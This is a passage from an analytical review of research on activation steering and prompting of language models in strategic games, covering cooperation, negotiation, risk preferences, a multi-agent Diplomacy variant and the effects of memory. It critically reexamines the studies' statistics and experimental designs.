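A feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. In Gemma 2B, the defection rate differed by only 3 points between adding and subtracting a feature for "trust". In Llama 3 8B, it differed by 53 points for a feature for "environment", from 42 per cent when Chojnacki added the feature to 95 per cent when he subtracted it. The cooperative choice was called "green", a word closely associated with the environment, so the feature may have made that word more likely and had little to do with cooperation. Swapping the two colours would show whether this explanation is right.

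Chojnacki tried 2,339 features for Gemma 2B alone. With that many, some will change the choice between two words in a particular prompt for reasons that would not carry over to another game.

### Agreeable players and their partners

None of these experiments included a partner that could respond. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, first against simple programs and then against each other. They steered Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, along the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

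Steering towards agreeableness had the largest effects. Against a program that always defected, it raised the model's median rate of cooperation from zero to 44 per cent, which gave the program many chances to exploit the model. Against a program that chose at random, it lowered the median rate of retaliation after a defection from 100 to 25 per cent. In a version with messages, the unsteered model's announcements typically differed from its moves in 70 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent or less for the agreeable model.

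Scores were counted in years in prison. Each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the other served five years. When both players were models steered towards agreeableness, they served 60 per cent fewer years in total than unsteered pairs. A pair serves at least two years a round, so the unsteered pairs must have averaged at least five. This means that both unsteered players cooperated in at most about a quarter of rounds.

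Agreeable players did well as a group but badly as individuals because of the payoffs. A player who cooperates instead of defecting adds one or two years to their own sentence and takes three or four off their partner's. Steering one player therefore has a larger immediate effect on the partner than on the player itself, as it did in the truel when Red held fire.

The same agreeableness vector could make a model look bolder in one game and more timid in another, because agreeableness isn't the opposite of defensiveness. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting limits the sentence to three years, so an agreeable player, who is more likely to cooperate, takes more risk than an unsteered one. In Diplomacy, an agreeable player might refrain from attacking, which would look more defensive.

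### Polite buyers

In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered a Llama 3.1 8B buyer that negotiated with a Mistral 7B seller over second-hand goods. Before building the vector, they looked for the layers that most influenced whether the model preferred a suitable next word, such as "possible", to an unsuitable one, such as "impossible". For negotiation, these were layers 2 and 4 of 32, much earlier than the layer Sun and Zhang used.

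The buyer replied twice in each of 515 longer negotiations. In the table, the steered buyer received the vector for both replies, and the instructed buyer had a prompt telling it to bargain politely for the lowest price. The first six rows show how often the buyer used each style. The price gain is how far the final price was below the price recorded in the original human negotiation.

| Measure | Unsteered | Instructed | Steered |
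|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 18% | 38% | 51% |
| Hedging | 25% | 36% | 48% |
| Apologies | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Indirect requests | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| Directness | 47% | 30% | 21% |
| Dismissiveness | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| Agreement rate | 4.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| Price gain | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.71% |

Steering clearly changed the buyer's manner, but the differences in agreement rate and price were not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that manner does not affect the outcome. If the agreement rates are percentages, as they appear to be, only about one negotiation in 15 or 20 ended in a deal, and a test with so few deals could easily miss a real improvement.

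In a larger test of 5,155 negotiations, with only one reply from the buyer in each, steering did improve the price significantly. The unsteered buyer paid 0.31 per cent more than the recorded price, and the steered buyer paid 0.52 per cent less. On a $200 item, the difference is about $1.70. The instructed buyer did nearly as well as the steered one, paying 0.40 per cent less than the recorded price.

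Chebrolu and colleagues also conclude that the shifts are "agent-local", meaning that each agent's manner follows its own steering. This would limit spillover from one agent to the other, but the experiment couldn't test it. Some of the paper's tables list both agents as steered, but according to the methods section, only Llama, the buyer, ever received the vector. The researchers steered the buyer's first reply, its second, both or neither. Steering both replies changed the buyer's manner no more than steering only the second, but that comparison doesn't measure any effect on the seller. The researchers could test whether politeness spreads by comparing the seller's words when the buyer was steered and when it was not.

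### Steering the attitude to risk

Vectors for risk are more closely related to the turtle tendency than vectors for altruism or politeness. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built three risk vectors for Gemma 2 9B and compared them. The simplest was the average difference between the activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and those for words such as "safety" and "caution". It had little effect on the model's choices. This may be partly because the word lists put "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety, and so mixed the riskiness of an outcome with how good it is.

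The most elaborate vector came from Gemma's own choices between pairs of gambles, which had different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. Gemma then compared the gamble it chose with a new one drawn at random, and so on for 3,000 choices. The method assumes that if Gemma values one gamble twice as much as another, it will choose the more valued one two times in three. The record of which gambles it kept gave an estimate of how much it valued each one.

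The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its activations. They used regression to predict its preferences from these activations, and took the coefficients as the steering vector. For the third vector, they did the same with the amounts the model was willing to pay for the gambles.

Adding either of the two vectors based on the model's decisions made Gemma choose risky options more often, and subtracting either made it choose sure ones. The tests used four choices, such as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. Zhu and colleagues selected the layer with the largest effect on these same four choices, so the effect would probably be smaller on new ones.

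It is less clear that the vectors represent an attitude to risk. Anyone who likes money prefers a gamble with a higher chance of $100, whatever their attitude to risk. The vectors may therefore partly represent how attractive a gamble looks, and adding them would then make gambles look better than sure sums. An experimenter could test this with two gambles that both average $50, one with an even chance of $0 or $100, and the other with a half chance of $50 and a quarter chance each of $0 and $100. A vector for risk-seeking should make the model prefer the first gamble, which has the wider spread, while a vector that made all gambles look better would not necessarily do so.

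The paper's sample prompt lists the gamble as option A and the sure sum as option B. If that order never changed, a vector that only made the model favour the letter A would appear to make it seek risk. A preference for one letter cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice-based vectors also changed the model's numerical ratings of how risky activities such as bungee jumping are. But those effects were strongest at much earlier layers, so a letter preference could still explain the changes in the model's choices.

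Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, also built a vector from models' behaviour, in this case their bets on a slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so the models lost 10 per cent of each bet on average. The researchers built the vector by subtracting the activations in low-bet rounds from those in high-bet rounds. Steering with it changed how much Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B bet, with a clearer effect on Gemma. Features from a sparse autoencoder could predict the models' risky betting, but steering with them did not change it.

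The slot machine's betting rule also had a large effect on risk-taking. Llama went bankrupt in 6 per cent of games when its bet was fixed and in 82 per cent when it could choose a new bet each round. The effect of steering under one betting rule may therefore be much larger or smaller under another.

Uncertainty is another possible target. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) steers how uncertain a model is about which action to take when it repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A less certain player may try more options, which could look like boldness even if its attitude to losses hasn't changed.

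### Games with several players

Unlike slot machines and lotteries, opponents in a strategy game can react to a player's caution. The closest work to steering in a strategy game with several players is Huh and Mohapatra's *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*. They learn the steering representations from how players' interactions develop over time in records of play, instead of collecting paired responses for a named trait.

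They tested the method on γ-Bench, a set of eight classic games with several players and rounds that *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) introduced. They report consistent improvements in social and strategic performance across several families of open models. These improvements don't show whether the models became bolder or more cautious, because good play requires boldness in some games and restraint in others.

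No published study appears to have used activation steering to change how defensively a model plays a board game with several players. Outsiders can't steer Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Chan suggested tends to turtle, because its weights are not public. Mistral-Small is a better candidate because it is an open-weight model and often ordered its units to hold under Duffy and colleagues' baseline prompt.

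The results with gambles suggest building the vector from the model's own moves instead of from words about courage and caution. Duffy and colleagues' method of replaying a single phase many times would produce both holds and attacks in the same position. If they came from different positions, the vector might represent crowding, because a model may hold more often on a crowded board. Even with replays, the vector might represent the word "hold" instead of defensive play, much as the environment feature may have represented "green". In that case, steering against it would reduce holds but leave orders to support a neighbour's hold unchanged.

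Incoherent output would be a particular problem in this test because the Diplomacy harness records failed orders as holds. Strong steering in either direction could therefore raise the hold rate, and a vector meant to make the model attack might appear to make it more defensive. The experimenter would have to count failed orders separately from holds the model chose.

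## An experiment that changed one of seven players

In Chan's Warring States games between seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6, only the prompt for Han, the weakest state, changed. Han never won with any of the prompts, but the winning states differed between prompts.

Chan has published two versions of the study, which explain this result differently. In the first, which covers 41 games, Chan argues that the kind of reflection the prompt demanded changed how Han's player made decisions, and that the effects then spread to the other states. For the second, from June 2026, Chan added 20 games and a test on isolated positions. The test did not support the first explanation, and Chan instead attributes the effect to memory and interaction over a whole campaign, calling the finding an observation rather than a definitive causal claim. Chan still treats Han's prompt as the source of the differences,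 which is hard to establish with only one campaign for each of the four main prompts.

### Oracles for the weakest state

In place of the control prompt's general questions, Han's player in the other games read the result of a divination.

One prompt used the I-Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination built around 64 hexagrams. Each hexagram is a figure of six broken or unbroken lines with a name, a judgment and a commentary. Every round, the software cast a hexagram by the traditional method of counting yarrow stalks, and Han's player had to say what the hexagram revealed about the board before giving orders. For example, the advice for Hexagram 6, "Conflict", is to stop halfway and avoid risks.

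Another prompt gave Han's player three cards from the 78-card Tarot deck, which stood for its situation, a hidden influence and a recommended posture. Each card came with a meaning and a one-word label such as "retreat", "hold" or "observe".

The last prompt tested whether the oracle's meaning mattered by presenting an I-Ching reading with the words of each sentence shuffled. The commentary on Hexagram 11, "Peace", thus began "great The departs, arrives the small".

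The other six players never saw these texts. Han's prompt could affect them only through Han's messages and orders, and through the lessons that all seven players wrote after each game.

| Han's prompt | Han's hold rate | Han's average peak of centres | Games Han survived | Most frequent winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.3% | 2.45 | 4 of 11 | Yan, 7 of 11 |
| I-Ching | 53.7% | 2.30 | 5 of 10 | Yan and Chu, 4 of 10 each |
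| Tarot | 61.2% | 3.00 | 3 of 10 | Qin, 5 of 10 |
| Scrambled I-Ching | 54.7% | 2.10 | 4 of 10 | Qi, 5 of 10 |

### How different the winners were

The total-variation distance measures how far apart two sets of results are. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of games that ended in result i under two prompts, the distance is

d = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the two prompts have identical shares and 1 when they have no result in common. Since each prompt's shares add up to 1, the total increase equals the total decrease, so adding up the increases alone also gives the distance.

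Chu's share of wins rose from 1 in 11 in the control games to 4 in 10 in the I-Ching games, an increase of 0.31. Qi's share and the share of draws each rose from 0 to 0.1. The distance is therefore 0.31 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.51.

The distance between the control and scrambled games is 0.71. Qi's wins account for 0.5 of this, because Qi won none of the control games and half of the scrambled ones. The remaining 0.21 comes from other results that became more common.

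With so few games, chance alone produces large distances. Randomly splitting the 21 results from the control and I-Ching games into groups of 11 and 10 would give an average distance of about 0.36 between the groups. The observed 0.51 is not far above that, while 0.71 is harder to attribute to chance. In Chan's own tests, too, the scrambled condition is the only one of the four that can be individually distinguished from the others.

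Chan also tested all four conditions together by shuffling the prompt labels among the 41 games. Only about one shuffle in 1,000 produced differences as large as the real ones. The evidence for particular states is weaker. Qi won 5 of 10 scrambled games and none of 11 control games, a difference with a p-value of 0.012. Correcting for the fact that any of the seven states might have stood out raises the p-value to about 0.09.

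Qin won 5 of 10 Tarot games and 1 of 11 control games, a difference with a p-value of 0.064. Adding the I-Ching and scrambled games to the comparison group lowers the p-value to 0.006. However, this treats the three non-Tarot conditions as interchangeable, although the study's main finding is that the winners differed between conditions. The paper's first version presented the Tarot result as one of two that survived correction for multiple tests. The second version acknowledges that the result depends on the comparison group.

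### What happened to Han

Han held more often under each of the three oracle prompts than under the control prompt, so by hold rate, all three strengthened the turtle tendency. Yet the paper describes the I-Ching as a framework that counteracts the model's risk aversion.

Chan bases this description on two results. The share of Han's orders that supported other states' units rose from 2.2 to 10.3 per cent. The share of defensive orders (holds and supports for Han's own units) was 1.8 percentage points higher when Han had lost territory in the I-Ching games, compared with 9 points higher in the control games and 12.3 in the scrambled ones. Neither result shows that Han became bolder, because a player can support a neighbour's unit to keep a shared enemy away, and a player whose caution stays constant may still be very cautious.

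The rise in the hold rate may be partly due to chance. If Han gave about 200 orders in the I-Ching games, similar to the 228 in the control games, the 9-point gap is nearly two standard errors. But that calculation treats every order as independent, and a player that held last round often has the same reason to hold this round, so the gap is less reliable than it looks.

A high hold rate can be misleading, because a player that holds often may still gain centres. Han held more often in the Tarot games than under any other prompt, and 78.3 per cent of its orders in them were defensive. But its average peak was also highest in those games, at three centres, while under the other prompts it seldom grew beyond the two it started with. If the games were independent, a difference in peaks this large among the four conditions would arise by chance about one time in 100.

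Chan's explanations of the Tarot games are hard to reconcile. One is that Han's expansion provoked its neighbours to combine against it, and another is that Han's passivity left a vacuum that Qin exploited. Both could be true if Han expanded at first and became passive later, but then the timing of its moves would matter more than its overall hold rate.

Han's survival rate changed little, from 36 per cent of the control games to 40 per cent (12 of 30) of the games with an oracle prompt. But with so few games, a true rise or fall of 30 percentage points could go undetected. Han never won, but that is even less informative, because a state that never wins under the control prompt cannot do worse. The differences in Han's peak territory also count against the paper's conclusion that the effects were felt elsewhere, because the number of centres Han reached is one of Han's own results.

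### The same positions without memory

For the second version, Chan tested whether the prompts change individual decisions. The test used 40 positions outside any campaign, with no lessons from earlier games and no live opponents. Chan gave the model each position eight times with each of three prompts (control, I-Ching and Tarot), for a total of 960 calls.

Chan compared the hold rates with a Friedman test, which ranks the three prompts within each position and checks whether any prompt tends to rank higher. Ranking within positions matters because a crowded position may lead to more holds under every prompt. Chan found no detectable difference between the prompts (p = 0.45).

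This is better evidence about Han's decisions than the campaigns provide, because the position stays the same while the prompt changes.

The test does not rule out an effect of the prompts on caution. If each call counts as one result, hold or no hold, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points. The test would therefore probably have detected a rise of 17 points, the gap between the Tarot and control campaigns, but it could have missed a rise of 9 points, the gap between the I-Ching and control campaigns.

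The Tarot prompt changed which moves the model chose (p = 0.021) but did not make it hold more. The I-Ching prompt had no detectable effect on its choices (p = 0.60). Both prompts made the model's reasoning about a third longer. Chan suggests that a model trained mainly on Western text might respond more to a Western oracle than to a Chinese one, and proposes testing Chinese models as well. Chan also acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that the Tarot prompt labels each card with a posture, while the I-Ching prompt leaves the model to work out what an abstract text implies.

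After these results, Chan abandoned the idea that reflecting on an oracle directly changes the model's attitude to risk. If the prompts did raise Han's hold rate in the campaigns, something absent from the isolated positions must have contributed. Lessons from earlier games may have done so. In one I-Ching game, Han's player read that a small state must "cling to terrain and position", not merely to promises. Such advice could make a player hold more often even if the current hexagram had no influence.

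### Half of the I-Ching treatment at a time

The I-Ching treatment had two parts. Han's player consulted a hexagram each round, and after the game it used hexagrams to reflect on what had happened, which shaped the lessons it carried forward. Chan ran ten more games with only the consultations and ten with only the reflections. Together with the control and full I-Ching games, these make a 2×2 design that covers every combination of the two parts.

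The added games often ended in stalemate, meaning that the software stopped them because no supply centre had changed hands for three rounds in a row. A stalemate differs from a draw because one state may be ahead when the game stops.

| | Control | Consultations only | Reflections only | Full I-Ching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stalemates | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Average length in rounds | 19.6 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
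| Won by Yan | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Won by Chu | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Won by Qi | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Won by Zhao | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Won by Qin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Won by Wei | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If the two parts worked independently, adding the reflections would change the stalemate rate by the same amount with or without the consultations. Without the consultations, the reflections raised the rate from 0 to 60 per cent. With them, the rate fell from 50 per cent to 0. The interaction is the difference between these changes:

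(0 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0) = −1.10

Adding the separate effects would predict stalemates in 110 per cent of games, so the combined rate had to fall short of that sum. But the 100 per cent limit accounts for only 0.10 of the interaction and cannot explain a fall to zero. When Chan shuffled the labels among the games, an interaction this large appeared about five times in 100,000. The paper calls the interaction the strongest statistical result in the dataset.

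Chan proposes that the consultations make Han's play erratic, which drives its neighbours into defensive positions unless the reflections turn the variety into a strategy. In this account, the reflections affect play only when a consultation prompts the model to recall them. The test on isolated positions gives the account little support, because it found no sign that consulting the I-Ching changes the model's moves. The account is also hard to reconcile with the reflections-only games. If the reflections had no effect without a consultation, Han should have played much as it did under the control prompt, where no game ended in stalemate.

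A deadlock that persisted from game to game would produce the same table. After a quiet game, the players in one campaign might write lessons about guarding their borders, which could lead to another quiet game and more lessons of the same kind. Five or six stalemates would then be one event repeated rather than separate effects of the prompt. If each column of the table is a single campaign, and two of the four campaigns fell into this pattern for reasons unrelated to Han's prompt, there is a one in six chance that they would be the two with half of the treatment.

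### Why Qin did not win

Qin won half of the Tarot games and none of the I-Ching games. Han supported other states' units more often under the I-Ching prompt, and in the first version, Chan proposed that this cooperation had slowed Qin's expansion.

For the second version, Chan checked the game records and rejected this explanation. Han gave too few supporting orders to hold back a much larger state. Qin also won none of the reflections-only games, in which Han did not cooperate at all.

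The records pointed to Chu instead. Chu's army can reach Qin's home territory through the Three Gorges, a corridor on the map with no supply centre. In the I-Ching campaign that Chan examined most closely, Chu broke into Qin's home in all ten games, typically in round 4 or 5. A state that loses its home centres so early is unlikely to win.

But Chu also invaded Qin's home in 8 of the 11 control games. A difference as large as that between 8 of 11 and 10 of 10 would arise by chance about one time in five. Across all the campaigns, the rate of these invasions ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on how many games the players had already played. When Chan compared games at the same stage of a campaign, Han's prompt made no detectable difference (p = 0.55). Chu's player may simply have learned from its own earlier games that the attack works.

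Chan's comparison also showed that Chu tends to do well when Qin does badly under several of the prompts, so that relationship is not evidence of an I-Ching effect either. It is still unclear why Chu, whose prompt never changed, would attack earlier because Han had read a hexagram. Chan proposes removing the link between Chu's territory and the Three Gorges and replaying the I-Ching condition. If Qin started winning and Chu's invasions stopped, that would confirm that Chu held Qin back through this corridor, but it would not show that Han's prompt led Chu to use it.

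Qin's lack of wins in the I-Ching games may have been due to chance. Qin won only one control game in 11, and if that were its true chance of winning, it would still win none of ten games 39 per cent of the time. The apparent suppression of Qin comes mainly from comparing the I-Ching games with the Tarot games rather than with the control games.

### Forty-one games in four campaigns

Chan calculated the p-values for the winners as if the games were independent, but the players carried lessons from one game to the next. If Chu discovers a good attack in its second game, it may use it in the next eight. Those later wins would reflect what happened in that campaign more than the effect of Han's prompt.

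Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which means treating related observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends reducing each independent run to one number and comparing those numbers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar advice for repeated answers from a single model.

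By that standard, the 41 games are four observations, one for each prompt. Comparing one control campaign with one scrambled campaign does not show how much two control campaigns would differ, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of a particular campaign's history. Playing more games in the same campaigns would not solve this problem.

If the results of n games in a campaign have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard estimate is that they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent games. With ten games and a correlation of 0.3, that is 10/3.7, or about 2.7 games. Nobody knows the true correlation here, because estimating it requires several campaigns with the same prompt.

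The study's history suggests that it could be high. An earlier set of control games included four from mixed campaigns, and Yan had won 4 of the 11 games in that set (36 per cent). After Chan replaced those four with new games from a single campaign, Yan's total rose to 7 of 11 (64 per cent). With the original games, Yan would have done about as well under the control prompt as under the I-Ching.

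The Tarot result was also unstable. The p-value for Qin's wins was 0.007 after six games, rose to 0.091 after ten games from scattered campaigns, then fell to 0.006 with ten games from one campaign. Chan interprets this as a sign that an unbroken memory strengthens the tendency each prompt creates. But the p-value would also change this way if, by chance, a different player came to dominate each campaign. Chan had a sound reason for wanting unbroken campaigns, but replacing games after their results are known can bias a study, even unintentionally. Fixing the number of campaigns and games in advance would remove that worry.

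Other researchers have dealt with the problem by repeating the whole simulation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a month of activity on a technology forum populated by language models. The simulation was run 30 times with the same settings but different random seeds, because chance events early in a run can change later interactions. A campaign of Diplomacy games is expensive, so running 30 per prompt may be unrealistic, but running only one is not enough.

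### Prompts that differed in several ways

Even with many campaigns, it would be hard to tell what had caused a difference, because Chan's prompts differed in several ways. The control prompt asked pointed questions about threats. The Tarot prompt recommended postures, and 58 per cent of the cards in the deck lean towards defence. The I-Ching prompt asked for an interpretation of an abstract text, and the lessons in that campaign also referred to hexagrams.

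Han's player also wrote more under some prompts. Its reasoning averaged 309 characters with the control prompt, about 450 with the I-Ching or Tarot, and 633 with the scrambled text. Longer reasoning could change play regardless of the content of the oracle text. Chan suggests testing this by adding a wordy but ordinary reflection prompt.

According to Chan, neither the particular hexagram nor the posture on the Tarot cards predicted Han's actions (p = 0.95 and 0.69), so it is less likely that Han simply obeyed each reading. The general tone of a deck or a book might still have affected Han, because a player that read cautious advice in most rounds might become more cautious in all of them.

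The scrambled text was meant to isolate the effect of meaning, and the first version called it "theoretically decisive", but it was only partly scrambled. Han's player always received the hexagram's number and its English name, such as "Peace", which Chan had kept on purpose. In many rounds it also received an intact judgment in Classical Chinese, which Claude can read, because the software shuffled words by splitting the text at spaces and Classical Chinese has none. Only the English commentary was reliably garbled.

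The scrambled games differed most clearly from the control games, but they cannot show that nonsense changed who won. This is because the player may have responded to the hexagram's name, the Chinese judgment, the demand to interpret a confusing text, or the extra reasoning that this demand produced.

The ordinary I-Ching prompt also changed during the campaign. In the first six games, an error left the name, judgment and commentary blank, so Han's player saw only the hexagram's number and supplied the content from its training. The last four games included the full text. Yan won four of the first six games, nearly the same share as in the control games, and none of the last four. Chu won two games in each set. The shared dominance of Yan and Chu therefore combines results from games with two different prompts. Chan acknowledges that the text, the growing memory or chance could explain the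 shift.

### What is left to replicate

The result of the memory-free test is the easiest to defend because it does not depend on treating the games of a campaign as independent. In 40 fixed positions, Claude Opus 4.6 showed no detectable change in its hold rate when it consulted an oracle. In the campaigns, different states dominated, some campaigns froze, and Han won nothing. These results are consistent with a spillover effect from Han to the other players but do not establish one, because four campaigns with identical prompts might also have produced different winners.

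Chan argues more broadly that when researchers test AI systems by altering one agent, they should also check the other agents' results. This is sensible advice even if Han's prompt had no effect, since the truel already shows that one player's restraint can matter more to a rival than to that player. Chan also conjectures that any small, lasting bias in one agent's reasoning might grow through memory in the same way, but has tested only the oracles.

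No independent replication appears to have been published. Chan has released summary data and the scripts for the statistics, so others can check the calculations. The game software is available on request, and individual games can be replayed online. Chan is keeping the full records of messages and prompts private for planned creative works. Without them, outsiders would find it hard to trace how a message from Han might have influenced Chu.

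Repeating the experiment with another model, perhaps in the Diplomacy harness of Duffy and colleagues as Chan suggests, would leave the cause just as uncertain if each prompt again had only one campaign. With three campaigns per prompt, the results for the two prompts would separate completely by chance one time in ten. With four per prompt, this would happen about one time in 35. Four campaigns per prompt, at ten games each, would take 80 games in total, compared with the 61 that Chan has already played across six conditions.

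Running a second control campaign first would take fewer resources. If Yan again won most of the games, the differences in results between prompts would be more credible. If Qi or Qin won most of them instead, the winner would have changed as much as it did in Chan's experiment, even though Han's prompt had stayed the same.

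## How memory and messages carry a change to other players

If Han's prompt affected who won Chan's games, the effect must have reached the other players through the board position, Han's messages, or their memories of earlier rounds and games.

### Three routes and how to separate them

A change in how one player plays can affect the others through the board, even if nobody reacts to it. For example, if a player leaves a centre empty and a neighbour was already planning to move there, the neighbour gains the centre without changing its plans. To isolate this effect, an experimenter could run single games without messages or memories, first against programs that follow fixed plans and then against models that can adapt. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much the neighbours' reactions add.

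An experimenter could separate the effect of messages from the effect of moves by running two copies of the changed agent, one with the altered prompt and one with the control prompt. The software would send the messages of one copy and submit the moves of the other. Comparing all four combinations of messages and moves would show which affects the rivals. A copy may promise moves that the other doesn't make, so the experimenter would also have to count broken promises.

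Chan searched the messages from all 61 games and found no significant difference between the main prompts in how often Han proposed cooperation or broke promises of peace. Friendlier diplomacy therefore probably does not explain why the winners differed. But these counts would not show whether a single message to Chu had revealed where Qin was weak.

Players' memories of earlier games can keep an effect going after its cause is removed. An experimenter could test this by letting six players complete a campaign against an altered Han, then restoring Han's control prompt and checking whether the six still play differently from players who remember only control games. Chan proposes a related test that removes Han's own lessons but keeps the oracle. That would show whether Han's memory matters, but it would leave the other six players' memories in place.

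A change can also fail to spread because the neighbours don't act on what they see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical models to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from the activations of three open language models. These readings were usually more accurate than the answers the language models gave when asked. Acting optimally on the readings would have raised the language models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. The language models also gave extra weight to the earliest and latest events, so a change in a player's opening moves may have more influence than the same change in the middle of a game. An experimenter could test this by altering the player in only one of those periods.

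### Longer memories and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of past rounds that models can see affects cooperation. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw the results of 0 to 80 previous rounds. The researchers prompted them to maximise their long-run payoff and told them that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The researchers ran seven models on four games, three times at each memory length, and collected about 378,000 written explanations of the models' choices.

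The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others in which cooperation benefits the group, but individuals may be tempted to defect or risk losing out if they cooperate. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points and both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also takes 2 points from the other. Cooperating means claiming 5. The trust game, described below, has two players with different payoffs.

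The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices when the models could see 2 rounds and when they could see 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
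| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |

Liu and colleagues call 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game "memory immune" because cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more. They call the other 18 "memory cursed", but the division is rough. In the trust game, Qwen counts as immune although its cooperation dipped to 90 per cent when it could see ten rounds, while Mistral counts as cursed after a fall of 3 points.

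Immunity may also have little to do with memory. In seven of the ten immune combinations, the players cooperated in at least 99.8 per cent of rounds whenever they had any record to read. Their records contained almost no defections, so a longer record gave them few more to react to. Adding invented defections to the record would show whether these models keep cooperating when the history is bad.

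For the opposite test in the trust game, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models they tested, and the recovery was smaller when they left more real rounds in place. Since the record's length stayed the same, its content must have caused the recovery.

### Does memory create caution or reveal it?

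Liu and colleagues describe the models with long memories as "history-following and risk-minimizing". They base this largely on how often the models' explanations use words from two lists, one of forward-looking terms such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and the other of terms such as "risk", "betray" and "protect myself". With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the matches in the immune combinations and 34 per cent in the cursed ones.

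The second list also includes "pattern" and "consistently", which may have nothing to do with risk. For example, Llama 4 Scout wrote that both players had "consistently chosen" the cooperative claim, and it kept cooperating. A separate count suggests that the models did not become more fearful. As the record grew, defensive words in GPT-OSS-20B's explanations fell slightly, from 14 to 13 per thousand, while cooperative words fell from 36 to 15.

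In most of these games, the choices also don't show a player's attitude to risk. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both greed and fear are reasons to defect.

The trust game is more informative because its two players have different reasons to defect. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Judging by the models' explanations, the first player earns 20 by defecting alone, which leaves the second with nothing. If only the second player defects, it gets 6 and the first gets 2. Since the second player earns less by defecting against a cooperative partner, its only reason to defect is protection. If the first player cooperates with probability p, the second earns 10p on average by cooperating and 6p + 4(1 − p) by defecting, so in a single round cooperating is better when p is above 50 per cent. The second player's choices would be the best measure of caution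 in this study, but the main results average the two players.

The models were ready to defect before they had any memory. With no record, every model cooperated in less than 15 per cent of trust games, and all except Mistral cooperated in less than 12 per cent of public goods games. The models usually cooperated when given a short record and often stopped when given a long one, but an invented friendly record restored much of the cooperation. These results fit a player that cooperates when the record looks good and otherwise defects. If that is right, memory reveals an existing habit rather than making the models cautious.

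Defecting in response to past defection can still be a mistake. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma are stuck defecting and earn 100 points each per round. If one cooperates, it gets nothing that round, but if this restores cooperation for good, it earns 200 instead of 100 in each later round. If the game has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, there are 99 later rounds on average, so cooperating is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of success. A player that never tries either thinks the chance is lower than that or is not looking ahead.

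Liu and colleagues tested the second possibility by training Mistral on forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose to at least 96 per cent in all four games. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative choices with short-sighted explanations would help to show whether the forward-looking explanations mattered.

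Writing out an explanation can also reduce cooperation. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round when it gave only its choice, but in 7 per cent of rounds when it explained itself first. That is the largest drop the researchers found for this model, and explanations sometimes increased cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma never cooperated without an explanation but did so 53 per cent of the time with one.

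### One player with a long memory

Liu and colleagues also tested spillover more directly than in the main experiment, by giving some players a memory of 80 rounds and others a memory of 2. The table shows how often the players with short memories cooperated, in per cent.

| Model | Trust game, both short | Trust game, partner long | Public goods, all short | Public goods, both others long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
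| Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 38 | 65 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 22 | 47 | 38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45 | 32 | 83 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 41 | 76 | 71 |
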